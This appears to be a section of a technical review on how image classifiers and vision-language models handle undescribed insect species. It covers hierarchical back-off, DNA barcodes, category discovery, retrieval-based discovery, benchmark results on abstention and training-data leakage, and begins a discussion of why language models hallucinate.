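### Backing off to a coarser label

The simplest partial answer extends the genus totals described earlier to families and higher ranks. The classifier outputs the most specific label whose total probability passes a threshold. Suppose the label set has five moths. Species A1 and A2 belong to genus A, and B1 is the only listed species in genus B, which is in the same family. C1 and C2 belong to another family. With a threshold of 90%, four photographs might give these results:

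| Photograph | A1 | A2 | B1 | C1 and C2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture of A1 | 94% | 3% | 2% | 1% | Species A1 |
| New species in genus A | 55% | 38% | 4% | 3% | Genus A (93%) |
| New genus that resembles both A and B | 28% | 20% | 46% | 6% | Family of A and B (94%) |
| New genus that resembles A | 55% | 38% | 4% | 3% | Genus A (93%) |

The last output is wrong. The moth belongs to a genus with no listed species, but the classifier gives it the same probabilities as a new species in genus A. Because the five probabilities add up to one, the genus totals do too, so summing still makes a closed-world assumption, now that every moth belongs to a listed genus. The problem is common, since 55% of the unlisted local moths in the Central American benchmark by Chen and colleagues belong to genera with no listed species.

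Genus B has only one listed species, B1, so the total probability for the genus always equals the probability of B1. A new species in genus B therefore gets the name B1 or a family label, but never the correct label, genus B.

Backing off to the genus avoids many wrong species names, but a genus label is no evidence that a moth is new. A hard photograph of a listed species, such as a worn A1 that could pass for A2, would get the same label.

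The threshold is meaningful only if the probabilities are calibrated. *Confident AI* (2022) points out that summing requires every softmax probability to be calibrated, not just the largest, which is difficult. It instead uses labelled examples to estimate how reliable each total is. Those examples come from known classes, so the estimates may not hold for new ones.

### A separate outcome for unlisted species

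Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2025), in *ProHOC*, add an outcome to every group in the tree for members that belong to none of its listed subgroups, such as "genus A, but neither A1 nor A2". They have no training photographs for this outcome, so they estimate its probability from how the classifier treats the listed species. Let P be the total probability of the listed species in a genus, and let H be the entropy, −Σ qₖ ln qₖ, where qₖ is each species' share of that total. H is zero when one species has the whole total and rises as the split becomes more even. If the moth belongs to the genus, the probability that its species is unlisted is

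(H + 1 − P) / (H + 1).

For the new species in genus A, P is 0.93 and H is about 0.68, so this probability is 45%, compared with 33% for A1 and 23% for A2. It is only 15% for the clear picture of A1. The formula works less well for genus B, which has only one listed species, so its H is always zero.

ProHOC also trains a separate network for each rank, since a network that only has to distinguish genera may learn features that all the species in a genus share. The team tested the method on iNaturalist photographs, with 721 known classes and 289 withheld ones. They sometimes removed a whole branch of the tree, so the correct answer for a withheld species could be a family or a broader group.

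When the team specified which rank to use, the separate networks placed 76.5% of the photographs of withheld species in the right group, and summed species probabilities placed 73.6%. When the system also had to choose the rank, the best version of ProHOC gave exactly the right group only 35.6% of the time, and accuracy on known species fell from 72.4% to 57.7%. *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification* (2022) describes an earlier method that moves down the tree until its confidence drops. In the same test, that method was right for 8.4% of withheld species and 68.1% of known ones.

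Many of ProHOC's wrong answers were close to the right one. For withheld species, its answers were on average 1.1 steps from the right one in the tree, compared with 2.2 for a classifier that always names a species. For known species, ProHOC's average distance was slightly smaller than that classifier's, even though its accuracy was lower. ProHOC must therefore have replaced some badly wrong species names with broader labels, and also given broader labels to some species it could have named.

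The confidence attached to these broader labels can be misleading. A follow-up paper, *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2026), examined the cases where ProHOC named a group instead of a species. In 59.2% of them, the answer was the correct group or a broader one that contained it. The rest were too specific or on the wrong branch, and answers with high confidence were no more likely to be right. Adding up the probabilities of a group and everything below it gave a confidence that did track accuracy. The classifier can therefore give a useful confidence that a moth is somewhere in genus A, but not yet that it is an unlisted species in that genus.

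In the follow-up, the team also trained the system on unlabelled photographs, using its own predictions as labels. As training continued, the labels it gave unknown species gradually became too specific, so the team ignored labels that first appeared unusually late. With 20 labelled photographs per known class, the system matched a network trained on all the labels. But the unlabelled photographs contained the same unknown species as the test, so the result is less relevant to a species that first appears after training.

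### DNA as a second source of evidence

A DNA barcode can place an insect in a taxonomic group when a photograph cannot. *Classifying the unknown* (Badirli and colleagues, 2023) combined barcodes and photographs for 32,848 insects of 1,040 species and withheld 243 of the species from training. The model treats the species in a genus as variations on a shared pattern, so it can estimate what an unseen species in that genus might be like. It assigns an insect to a known species if one fits, and otherwise to a genus.

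Using images and DNA together, the model named the right species for 96.66% of the insects from known species and the right genus for 81.39% of those from withheld species. Most of this accuracy came from the DNA. With images alone, the two figures were about 39% and 36%, while with DNA alone the model named the right genus for about 73% of the withheld insects. The withheld species had all been described already and were stand-ins for undescribed ones. The model also could not name a genus that was absent from its training data, a weakness it shares with backing off.

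The standard animal barcode is a stretch of 658 letters from a gene called COI. As *Inferring taxonomic placement from DNA barcoding allowing discovery of new taxa* (2022) explains, a good barcode varies little within a species and a lot between species. Researchers compare a specimen's barcode with a reference library and propose a new species if the closest match differs by more than a threshold. For the moths of Barro Colorado Island, Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 1.5%, or about ten letters.

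No single threshold of DNA difference suits every insect. Two species that separated recently may differ by fewer than ten DNA letters, while distant populations of one species may differ by more. This is one reason DNA clusters sometimes merge several species or split one. Laboratory problems also leave some specimens without a usable barcode. In *A multi-modal dataset for insect biodiversity with imagery and DNA* (2025), 97.5% of the specimens yielded a barcode, but only 89.6% passed the checks for quality and contamination.

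The reference library matters as much as the threshold, because a described species that nobody has sequenced also lacks a close match. *Inferring taxonomic placement* warns that some methods give unreliable matches when the library is incomplete, and that barcodes identify families, genera and species with less certainty than broader groups.

DNA barcodes can separate cryptic species that image classifiers cannot tell apart. *Improving Taxonomic Image-based Out-of-distribution Detection With DNA Barcodes* (2024) found that barcodes can also improve the detection of unknown taxa from images. But sequencing requires tissue, and camera traps that photograph moths and release them don't collect any.

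### Grouping the rejected photographs

Category discovery sorts unlabelled photographs into candidate classes, using labelled photographs of known classes as a guide to how much two classes usually differ. If it sorts 600 rejected photographs into 50 groups that look like separate species, an expert can start with one photograph from each group. *Category Discovery* (He, Liu and Han, 2025) distinguishes two versions of the task. In novel category discovery, every unlabelled photograph shows a new class. Generalised category discovery allows a mixture of known and new classes, which is what a trap produces.

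Many methods turn each photograph into a list of features and then run k-means, an algorithm that divides the photographs into k groups around k centres. The new groups have numbers instead of names. To measure accuracy, researchers pair the groups with the true classes in the way that gives the best overall agreement. If a group contains seven photographs of one species and three of another, and the pairing assigns it to the first species, seven of the ten count as correct.

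Somebody has to choose k, the number of classes, and nobody knows the right value for undescribed moths. *SEAL* (2025) notes that most of the literature avoids this problem by using the true number, and *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) still calls this common practice. One way to estimate k is to try many values and keep the one that best recovers the known classes.

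He and colleagues list estimates of the total number of species in a collection of 200 bird species, 100 of them known. With one pretrained network, the estimates from different methods ranged from 170 to 231. The lowest implies only 70 new species instead of 100. Two methods that used a newer network did better, with estimates of 202 and 211, but one of them estimated 123 for a collection of 100 aircraft models.

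A wrong estimate of the number of new classes makes the grouping worse. *Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) reports that its method's average accuracy fell by about 5.7 percentage points on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, when the method had to estimate that number. *Consistent Supervised-Unsupervised Alignment for Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) uses the largest of several estimates to be cautious. That makes sense for species discovery, because an expert can reunite two halves of one species by comparing them but may never notice a second species hidden inside a group. Some splitting is likely with moths anyway, because the males and females of some species look different.

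Even the best methods group new species unreliably when the species are hard to tell apart. A comparison by He and colleagues used photographs of dried plants from 683 species, 341 of them known. The best method placed 48.2% of the photographs of new species in the matching group, and the others placed between 24% and 37%. On 37 breeds of cats and dogs, the best result for new breeds was 96.5%. Most methods also learn from the unlabelled photographs they are tested on, so these results do not show how well the groups would fit later photographs.

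Rare species are a more basic obstacle, because grouping requires at least two photographs of the same species. The plant collection has about 37 unlabelled photographs per species, but the set from Barro Colorado Island has 197 photographs of 133 unlisted species, so at least 69 of those species appear only once. The best possible result for these is a group of one, which is hard to distinguish from an odd photograph of something else. DNA clustering handles this case better, because a barcode far from all others can form its own cluster and the threshold removes the need to choose k.

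### From a group to a new label

In the open-world recognition loop, a person labels the rejected inputs before the system learns them, so grouping them first would save that person work. Bendale and Boult designed their version so that learning a new class would be almost instantaneous. It represents each class by the average of its features, after a transformation that it learns once from an initial set of classes. The score for a class is proportional to

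1 − d/τ,

where d is the distance from the photograph to the class average and τ is a cut-off. If τ is 10 and the distances to three classes are 4, 12 and 15, only the first score is positive, so the photograph belongs to the first class. If the distances are 11, 12 and 15, no score is positive and the system labels the photograph unknown.

The system adds a class by averaging the features of its labelled photographs and storing the result. In Bendale and Boult's tests on ImageNet, learning the initial transformation took 15 hours for 50 classes and 22 hours for 200, but adding a class afterwards took little longer than extracting its features. With 500 known and 500 unknown classes, accuracy was almost 74% higher than for a similar classifier that could not reject photographs as unknown.

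This method is fast, but its transformation stays fixed, so it can tell a new moth from its relatives only by features that were useful for the initial classes. Retraining the whole network would remove this limitation but take much longer. As a compromise, the system in *BOWL* (2024) keeps training but selects the most useful examples, so it needs substantially less data.

Labelling a new class is a far greater obstacle than computing. The ImageNet classes already had labels, so the experimenters only had to reveal them. For an undescribed moth, a taxonomist has to compare the specimen with related species, establish that no existing name applies, and publish a description. *TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and Deng, 2025) describes insect species discovery as manual, slow and severely limited by scarce taxonomic expertise.

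Automated collection can easily find new species faster than taxonomists can describe them. According to *Machine Learning Challenges of Biological Factors in Insect Image Data* (2022), the international BIOSCAN project planned to take more than 1.5 million specimen photographs a year, each needing a taxonomic classification. Specimens from 15 traps in Costa Rica formed 53,945 DNA clusters. If only half of those were undescribed species, describing them would take all the world's insect taxonomists about four and a half years at the present rate of 6,000 species a year.

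However, developers can run the loop before a species has a formal name by using a DNA cluster number as a provisional label, retraining the classifier on photographs of that cluster, and replacing the number when a taxonomist publishes a name. This is probably the only way to run the loop at a useful speed for tropical insects. But the classifier inherits the clusters' errors, including distinct species merged into one cluster, and the method works only where someone has collected and sequenced specimens.

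### Is a failed search a discovery?

A system that searches a collection of reference photographs can learn a new class without retraining, because developers only have to add its photographs to the collection. *DeepTaxon* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, with an index of 400,000 photographs of 10,000 species. Given a new photograph, DeepTaxon finds the 16 species in the index that look most similar and retrieves four photographs of each. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, compares these photographs with the new one and outputs either one of the 16 names or the word "discovery".

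The training labels come from the search itself. The right answer is the name of the correct species if it is among the candidates, and "discovery" if it is not. This supplies thousands of training examples without extra work by experts, and many of them are difficult because the candidates resemble the correct species.

DeepTaxon named the right species for 60.1% of 10,000 test photographs of indexed species, compared with 34.6% for simply choosing the most similar species. The team then tested it on categories that were missing from the index, and compared it with a softmax confidence threshold that they had set to lose no more than a twentieth of the classifier's accuracy:

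| Photographs of categories missing from the index | Called "discovery" by DeepTaxon | Rejected by softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 15.6% | 9.2% |
| Dogs | 42.9% | 33.1% |
| Flowers | 49.4% | 26.2% |
| Food | 95.7% | 74.5% |
| Cars | 99.8% | 77.0% |
| Aircraft | 99.9% | 92.9% |

The results for cars and aircraft are weak evidence about species discovery, since the index contains only living things. Of the test categories, the butterflies are the closest to undescribed moths, and DeepTaxon gave about 84% of them the name of an indexed species. An older network with a different rejection score rejected 18.9% of the butterflies, slightly more than DeepTaxon did, but it was much worse at naming species. All the test categories, including the butterflies, were already known to people.

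DeepTaxon's definition of a discovery also differs from a biologist's. Its training rule labels a photograph a "discovery" whenever the correct species is not among the candidates, even if that species is already described and indexed. The correct species was missing from the 16 candidates for 20.2% of the test photographs of indexed species, so the rule would label all of these discoveries. The share also depends on the number of candidates, a setting unrelated to biology. It would be 40.7% with 4 candidates and 13.5% with 32.

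Suppose a survey produces 9,900 photographs of indexed species and 100 of undescribed ones, and the search works as well as it did in the test. A model that followed the training rule perfectly with 16 candidates would report all 100 undescribed moths as new, along with about 2,000 of the indexed ones, so fewer than one in twenty of its reported discoveries would be new to science. DeepTaxon does not follow the rule perfectly, and its 39.9% error rate on indexed species combines wrong names with false discoveries, so its false alarm rate could be much lower.

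A failed search is evidence that the index contains no good match for that photograph. The species may be undescribed, described but missing from the index, or indexed with photographs taken from a different angle. A successful search does not prove that the species has been described, because an undescribed species will usually retrieve a relative that looks like it. If specimens are available, their DNA barcodes can expose many of the false discoveries, since a species in the DNA library should match its own entry. A taxonomist would still have to examine the specimens that match nothing in either the photo index or the DNA library.

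## Does training on web-scale data remove the problem?

A model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned photographs from the web can name far more things than a classifier with 636 outputs, and its developers do not have to fix its label set in advance. Classes that they forgot to list are therefore much less of a problem. But web-scale training cannot supply a name for a species that has none, and in published tests these models have been poor at recognising when to withhold a species name.

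### Recognition without a fixed list

CLIP, released in 2021, and later vision-language models of the same type use one network to turn a photograph into a list of numbers and another to do the same for text. Training on captioned photographs brings the lists for each photograph and its caption closer together. To classify a new photograph, a user types candidate names, and the model picks the one with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. To add a class, the user only has to type another name. *Neural Catalog* (2025), which applies this approach to species, therefore describes its label space as open and ever-expanding.

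Multimodal language models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5 do not need a list of candidate names, because they write their own answers. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on photographs from 625 ImageNet classes after correcting the labels. GPT-4o named the right class for 82.4% of the photographs when the prompt listed all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and for 77.6% when it listed none. When there was no list, the team matched each answer to the class name closest in meaning. Two of the four models tested both ways did better without the list. Such models had looked weaker in earlier comparisons, partly because an answer was marked wrong if it did not match a listed name exactly.

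The best classifier trained specifically on ImageNet was still ahead, at 90.0%. But on 1,894 photographs that showed a single class and were originally mislabeled, it got 26.8% right and GPT-4o got 38.3%. The classifier had probably learned some of ImageNet's mistakes. These results mostly cover everyday objects, because the team left out most wild animals as too hard to label without experts.

There is also some evidence that broad training helps with unfamiliar organisms. Earth Species Project's *What if a Model Knows More Than it Can Say?* (2026) describes an experiment with NatureLM-audio, a language model adapted to interpret animal sounds. Researchers blended it with the general language model it was built from, then tested the blend on recordings of species from families entirely absent from NatureLM-audio's training. Blending raised the F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken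 identifications, from 0.09 to 0.28. Each question came with a list of 40 species names that included the right one, so random guessing would score about 0.025. The model had therefore learned something that carries over to new families, although the general model's training text may also have described those animals' calls. The experiment did not test undescribed species, which have no name to put on the list.

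### Naming from text requires a name

Photographs of an undescribed moth may well be on the web, but no caption gives its species name, because there isn't one. CLIP's image network might still place such a photograph close to those of related moths, but the nearest species name would belong to one of those relatives. A multimodal language model has a similar problem, since it can only write a name it has learned or make one up.

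A written description can stand in for a name. *FishNet++* (2025) asked models to match photographs of fish with descriptions of 35,133 species, and all of them struggled, including GPT-4o. Even a perfect model would need someone to have written the description, so the set of labels can grow only as fast as people document species. Wang and colleagues, who built DeepTaxon, also doubt that multimodal language models can memorise the fine visual details of tens of thousands of taxa or reliably produce their Latin names. DeepTaxon therefore looks up reference photographs instead.

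Once a species has a name, a model can learn it from very few photographs. In *Contrastive Visual Data Augmentation*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) show a model a recently described animal and record which species it mistakes the animal for. Other models then list visible features that distinguish the two species, and an image generator produces pictures with those features to train the model further. With one real photograph per species, this raised accuracy by 12.3 percentage points over the best earlier way of creating extra training pictures. The method could shorten the delay between the publication of a name and a model's ability to use it, but it doesn't help in the years before the name is published.

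### A list of prompts is a label set

*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* pointed out in 2024 that giving a model a list of candidate names brings back the closed-world assumption. If a CLIP-type model receives the names of the 636 Central American moths, it returns one of them for an undescribed moth, just as the older classifier does. The user now sets the list instead of the network, but it is still finite.

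Softmax confidence has the same weakness here as in an ordinary classifier. It depends only on the differences between the similarity scores, so it can be high even if none of the names fits well.

The 2024 study tested six models on the same 50,000 ImageNet photographs twice, once with all 1,000 class names and once with the correct name removed, so every answer in the second round was wrong. The team then set each model's threshold to keep 95% of its correct answers from the first round. Only 46% to 58% of the answers above the threshold were correct, which means the models accepted roughly 53% to 69% of the photographs whose class was missing. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of the accepted answers correct discarded at least 88% of the correct ones.

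Raw similarity was an even worse guide than softmax confidence. For CLIP, its AUROC was 72.2%, compared with 79.7% for confidence. This resembles the result for moths in northeastern North America, where the level of the logits was less useful than the gaps between them.

Lengthening the list of class names does not solve the problem. In the experiments, adding more and more names made the models worse at both classifying and rejecting, presumably because each extra name is another chance for a wrong match. Even a list of every species name ever published would leave out most insect species.

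### When a model always answers "Unknown"

A multimodal language model that writes its own answers can also decline to name a species. Chiranjeevi and colleagues tested twelve such models in 2025 with their TerraIncognita benchmark. They asked each model for an insect's order, family, genus and species, and told it to write "Unknown" for any level it was not confident about.

Half of the benchmark consists of 200 iNaturalist photographs of 100 species that the team calls "known". The other half consists of 237 photographs, most of them taken at light traps in Ecuador, Brazil and Panama, of 100 species that the team calls "novel". The team explains in a footnote that "novel" means the models had probably seen few or no labelled pictures of these species. It does not claim that they are new to science, and another entomologist might recognise many of them.

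The headline score for novel insects, which mainly measures correct abstention, ranged from 55% to 88%. These are the results for eight of the twelve models:

| Model | Known insects given any species name | Correct response to novel insects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.0% | 55.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.0% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0% | 58.6% |
| o3 | 31.5% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 77.6% |
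| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.0% | 87.76% |
| Grok 2 Vision | 1.0% | 87.76% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | 87.76% |

Three models have exactly the same top score on novel insects, 87.76%, and almost never named a known species either, which is suspicious. That score is 208 right out of 237. Experts had been able to give a species label to 12 of the novel species, and abstaining on those would presumably count as an error. If these 12 species account for 29 photographs, which is plausible at two or more photographs each, then a program that wrote "Unknown" every time, without looking at the photographs, would get the other 208 right and match the top score. Its overall F1 score would be 64.50%, exactly what Claude 3 Opus got.

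GPT-4.1 withheld a species name only slightly more often for novel insects than for known ones. It withheld a name for 39% of the known insects and for between 49% and 63% of the novel insects outside the 29 labelled photographs, depending on how it handled those 29. For comparison, purpose-built moth classifiers can detect about half of unlisted local moths at a false alarm rate of 5%, although on different photographs.

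The table also makes the models that named many known insects look better than they were, because that column counts any species name as correct, even a wrong one. GPT-4.1 named a species for 61% of the known photographs, but its F1 score for species was zero, and no model's was above 3%. A model that can't identify an insect should answer "Unknown" whether or not anyone has described the species. "Unknown" was therefore the right response to most of the known insects too, but the benchmark counts it as a failure. The benchmark shows that in 2025 an "Unknown" from one of these models was very weak evidence that an insect was unusual.

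The models were much better at identifying broad groups. GPT-4.1 and o3 both had perfect F1 scores for the order of known insects, but on novel insects o3's score fell to 53% and GPT-4.1's to just under 50%. For families, their scores fell from about 44% to about 16%. So even a cautious answer at a higher rank was less reliable for novel insects, where caution is most needed.

An entomologist also reviewed the explanations that models gave for about 20 of the photographs. One model identified a moth as *Rivula propinqualis*, citing its straw colour, resting posture and faint stripes. Many unrelated moths share those traits, and the species lives more than 1,000 kilometres further north. The entomologist thought the moth might be undescribed. Another explanation gave the correct order but cited a coiled tongue that was not visible in the picture. A fluent explanation is therefore not evidence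 that the model used the features that would separate a new species from its relatives.

### Ten thousand vertebrates from Colombia

A more recent test shows how much a model's ability to name species still depends on public documentation. Paez Salamanca (2026), in *Is conservation AI ready?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 10,000 iNaturalist photographs of vertebrate species that occur in Colombia. The prompt said that the animal was seen in Colombia and required a family, genus and species every time, so the model could not abstain. It named the right species for 948 photographs, or 9.5%.

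| Group | Correct species |
|---|---|
| Reptiles | 18.9% |
| Mammals | 17.2% |
| Birds | 4.5% |
| Fishes | 4.0% |
| Amphibians | 2.6% |

The sample behind these figures contained 2,000 photographs from each group and gave rare genera as much weight as common ones. Most people photograph common animals, so the figures do not predict accuracy on an ordinary set of wildlife pictures. But the equal weighting makes the sample a better guide to how the model handles poorly documented species.

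Accuracy was higher for species with more public photographs and lower for those described recently. Among mammals with the same number of photographs, a description date one standard deviation more recent cut the odds of a correct answer by about 70%. Reptiles showed the same tendency. For birds, fishes and amphibians, the description date had no clear effect once the analysis accounted for the number of photographs.

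The study's fitted curves are less convincing than the overall pattern. They estimate 41% accuracy for a mammal species with fewer photographs than 90% of the others, which is more than twice the measured average for all mammals. If accuracy rises with the number of photographs, accuracy for such a species should be below average. The curves give extra weight to confident answers, but that seems too small an adjustment to explain the gap.

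Many errors were far from the right answer. In a typical fish family, the model named an animal that was not a fish in nearly a fifth of its wrong answers. Its confidence labels did little to help find such errors, because it rated 84% of its answers "medium" and only 1.5% "high".

Paez Salamanca began the study after using ChatGPT to sort camera-trap pictures from a reserve in northern Colombia. One picture showed a porcupine, *Coendou vossi*, that taxonomists recognised as a separate species only in 2025, when they revised a group of similar porcupines. ChatGPT gave it a superseded name that is still in public databases and would have been acceptable a few years earlier. The case shows how an undescribed species can already be in a training set, under the name of the species from which taxonomists later separate it.

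ChatGPT made a different error with a small marsupial in the same reserve. It identified the animal as *Bassariscus sumichrasti*, a raccoon relative found from southern Mexico to Panama, even though the prompt had mentioned Colombia. An expert identified it as *Metachirus myosuros*. Checking the name against a range map would have caught this mistake, but not the one about the porcupine.

Paez Salamanca repeated the large test with Claude and Gemini models and found similar patterns. None of these tests covers the newest systems. Kyoseva (2026), in *New study maps where AI species identification fails*, credits the study's poster to ChatGPT-5.5, a later version than the one the study tested.

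### Photographs that cannot settle the species

GPT-5.2 might have done much better if it had been free to decline, provided it declined on the right photographs. *RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) tested that ability on photographs of birds. It compared 3,253 photographs that iNaturalist users had been unable to identify beyond the genus with 31,885 that show enough to identify the species. Users could not identify the species in the first group because it can only be told apart by song, the bird was partly hidden or the picture was poor.

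Unanswerable bird photographs test ambiguity, not new classes. Nearly all bird species have names, so each photograph presumably shows a named species. A photograph of an undescribed moth, by contrast, may be sharp and show every feature an expert would want. In both cases, the classifier should still withhold the species name.

The team scored each photograph by the model's uncertainty and measured how well the scores separated unanswerable photographs from answerable ones. The 16 models had AUROCs between 39% and 53%, and most did slightly worse than guessing. One likely reason is that the unanswerable photographs come mainly from a few large, well-photographed genera. GPT-5 named the right genus for 58.6% of the unanswerable photographs but only 45.6% of the answerable ones. The models may have been more confident about the unanswerable photographs because they were better at recognising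 the genus, even though the species was impossible to determine.

How often a model declined in words to answer depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Lawrence and colleagues wrote 15 versions of the same instruction. With one open-weight model, InternVL3, the abstention rate on unanswerable photographs typically varied between 3% and 23%. Another, Qwen2.5-VL, abstained on 15% on average, and on 67% when instructed to refuse if unsure. Gemma 3 abstained on only 1% or 2% regardless of the prompt. An abstention rate measured with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the rate with different wording.

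When models did abstain, they often gave the wrong reason. They tended to cite poor image quality and almost never the need to hear the bird's song. Someone who relied on that explanation would take a sharper picture, which still would not be enough to identify the bird.

The wording of a request also affects how well a model names animals. NatureLM-audio could give the common name or the scientific name of an animal from its call, but did far worse when asked for both at once. Blending it with the original language model raised its accuracy on the combined request from 6% to 45% on one dataset and from 12% to 63% on another. As Earth Species Project argues, the model had information about the sounds that it did not use when answering some questions. Some of the apparent gaps in knowledge in these tests may be the same kind of failure, which better training could fix.

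Knowing the location helped models name birds but did little to help them decide when to abstain. When Lawrence and colleagues used range maps to limit the candidates to birds that live where the photograph was taken, classification improved greatly in every model. But the average separation between answerable and unanswerable photographs rose by only two points, and it fell for the multimodal language models.

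### Unusual concepts and fine distinctions

Two benchmarks from late 2026 measure how well models recognise classes that do have names. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents OODConceptBench, which pairs 30,752 images with 560 phrases for unusual things, including recent inventions, fictional objects and culturally specific items. The team tested 37 CLIP-type models and counted a concept as recognised if the model's similarity score for the image and the phrase passed a threshold. They set the threshold so that only about 5% of ordinary pictures would pass it for any phrase.

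The best model recognised 79.8% of the full set and 59.6% of a harder subset. The averages for each release year were:

| Release year | Full set | Harder subset |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 61.6% | 22.8% |
| 2022 | 73.6% | 48.4% |
| 2023 | 62.9% | 41.1% |
| 2024 | 74.6% | 51.4% |
| 2025 | 72.5% | 52.4% |

The harder subset exaggerates the progress since 2021. Luo and colleagues built it from images that one 2021 CLIP model matched poorly with their phrases, and all the 2021 models in the comparison belong to the same CLIP family, so they were bound to do badly on it. The gain of 11 points on the full set is a fairer measure. The subset probably also has a higher share of wrongly labelled web pictures, since a picture that does not show the concept will match its phrase poorly.

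Luo and colleagues conclude that later models are not necessarily better at recognising unusual concepts. The yearly averages support this only weakly, because they depend on which models the team included. Two of the 2023 models learned from unusually small datasets, and leaving them out raises that year's average on the full set from 62.9% to 70.0%. The lack of improvement between 2024 and 2025 is stronger evidence, although it comes from only seven models. The comparison includes no multimodal language models.

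Organisms are much harder to classify at finer taxonomic ranks. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open-weight models on photographs from ten groups of organisms. Accuracy fell from 72% for the phylum to 12% for the scientific name. Larger models were better mainly at the broad ranks. This is discouraging for species discovery, because most new species belong to known genera and differ from known species only in fine details.

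BioCLIP-2, a model trained specifically on organisms, named the right class (a rank between phylum and order) for 87.4% of the photographs and the right species for 54.4%. The figures for a general model, presumably the strongest of the 18, were 73.1% and 26.9%. But BioCLIP-2 was trained on TreeOfLife-200M, and Rayeed and colleagues drew their test photographs from the same collection, so its lead is probably inflated.

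### Was the class really absent from training?

Nearly every experiment on novelty withholds a class that people already know. With a web-scale model, experimenters usually cannot confirm that the class was also absent from the training data. Zhou and colleagues note that companies do not let outsiders inspect the data behind models such as GPT-4o and Gemini. Even a model with public image data may include a component whose training data are not public, as does the version of LLaVA-1.6 built on the language model Yi-34B. Searching the data for the class's name cannot confirm its absence either, because a text can describe an animal without naming it.

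*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) shows how hard it is to remove a class deliberately. The researchers trained a LLaVA model after deleting every image-text pair that mentioned a zebra or probably showed one, and did the same for other classes, such as bananas and umbrellas. When they asked the language part of the model about a horse-like animal with black and white stripes, it still recognised the zebra, because its earlier training on text had covered zebras. The researchers warn that information about the deleted classes may have leaked in other ways they do not know about. A withheld zebra is therefore a poor substitute for an undescribed moth, which is missing from the text as well as the captions.

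Leakage can make a model look better or worse. If a held-out class was in the training data, the model may name it correctly, and the experimenters may credit it with generalising to something new. If the task is to reject the class, the same exposure can lower the model's score, as it did with the scanned memos. Lawrence and colleagues left BioCLIP-2 out of their test after finding that its training data overlapped with 57% of their answerable photographs.

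The test photographs can also be contaminated with objects from the known classes. *COSTARR* (2025) cites a finding that one widely used set of supposedly unknown classes overlaps by more than 40% with ImageNet's 1,000 known ones. The same earlier work found contamination of 59.5% in Places, a collection of scenes, and 20.0% in a collection of textures. When a detector correctly accepts a known object in one of these pictures, the benchmark counts it as an error.

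Zhou and colleagues avoid much of this with NovelSpecies, a set of 2,240 photographs of animals described in 2023 and 2024. Experimenters test each model only on species described after the latest date covered by any of its training data. For example, the dataset lists the clouded tiger cat, *Leopardus pardinoides*, as described in April 2024, so a model whose training data ended in 2023 could not have learned from an account of that discovery.

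Zhou and colleagues say that describing a species after the training cutoff guarantees that the model has never seen it. This goes too far, because only the name is certain to be new. People had surely photographed clouded tiger cats before 2024, probably labelling them as another tiger cat, and those pictures could be in the training data. The porcupine from Colombia illustrates the same problem. A stricter test would use photographs taken after the cutoff and leave out species that taxonomists had split from a well-photographed one. However, it would exclude many recent discoveries and favour species that look distinctive, which are easier to detect.

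Such a test also goes out of date. Once a description is on the web, the next model may learn from it, so species described in 2024 are of little use for testing a model trained on data from 2026. For this reason, Chiranjeevi and colleagues planned to replace about a quarter of their photographs every three months, but their project page shows only the original results.

None of these studies tests the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may well name many more described species than GPT-5.2 did, but it is less certain that they are better at declining to name a species when they should. In the bird test, the largest version of MetaCLIP, a CLIP-type model, named 11.8% of the species correctly, compared with 6.8% for the smallest version. But it scored lower than the smallest version at separating unanswerable photographs from answerable ones (42.5% compared with 47.2%).

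## How should a deployed assistant handle something no one has catalogued?

Given a photograph of an undescribed moth, an assistant built on a language model can write "I don't know", describe the wings, ask where the user took the picture, or search a database. A classifier with 636 outputs can only pick one of them or withhold its answer. But the assistant's extra options help only if the model detects that no known species fits. If the moth looks like a familiar species, the assistant will probably write that species' name.

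Most research on this problem uses questions of fact, such as a stranger's birthday, instead of new kinds of thing. These tests show how readily assistants guess, but they are weaker evidence about whether an assistant would recognise a new class. A birthday question has a right answer that a search may find, whereas an undescribed moth has no species name yet, so any species name the assistant gives is wrong and a search can only return a related species.

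### Facts that appear once

Language models first learn to imitate a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model trained this way will produce plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, even if the text contains no errors.

The proof treats the model as a classifier and tests it on statements, half of them true and half plausible but false. The classifier labels a statement true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible wrong answers to the question. The share of the model's outputs that are false is then at least about twice the classifier's error rate on this test.

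Each person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Suppose a model has learned the birthdays of 80% of people and gives all 365 dates equal probability for the rest. Since 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364, the model classifies every date for the remaining 20% of people as false, including the right ones. These right dates make up 20% of the true half of the test, so the classification error rate is 10%. Doubling that gives 20%, which is close to how often the model gives a wrong date when asked for a birthday (almost 20% of the time).

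To estimate how many facts a model has not learned, the team uses the Good-Turing idea that facts seen once indicate how many were never seen. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them whose question appears, with an answer, exactly once. If s is 20% and N is 100 million, the two middle terms subtract 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, which leaves a minimum error rate of about 18%. With a million examples the minimum falls to about 8%, and with 10,000 the formula guarantees nothing.

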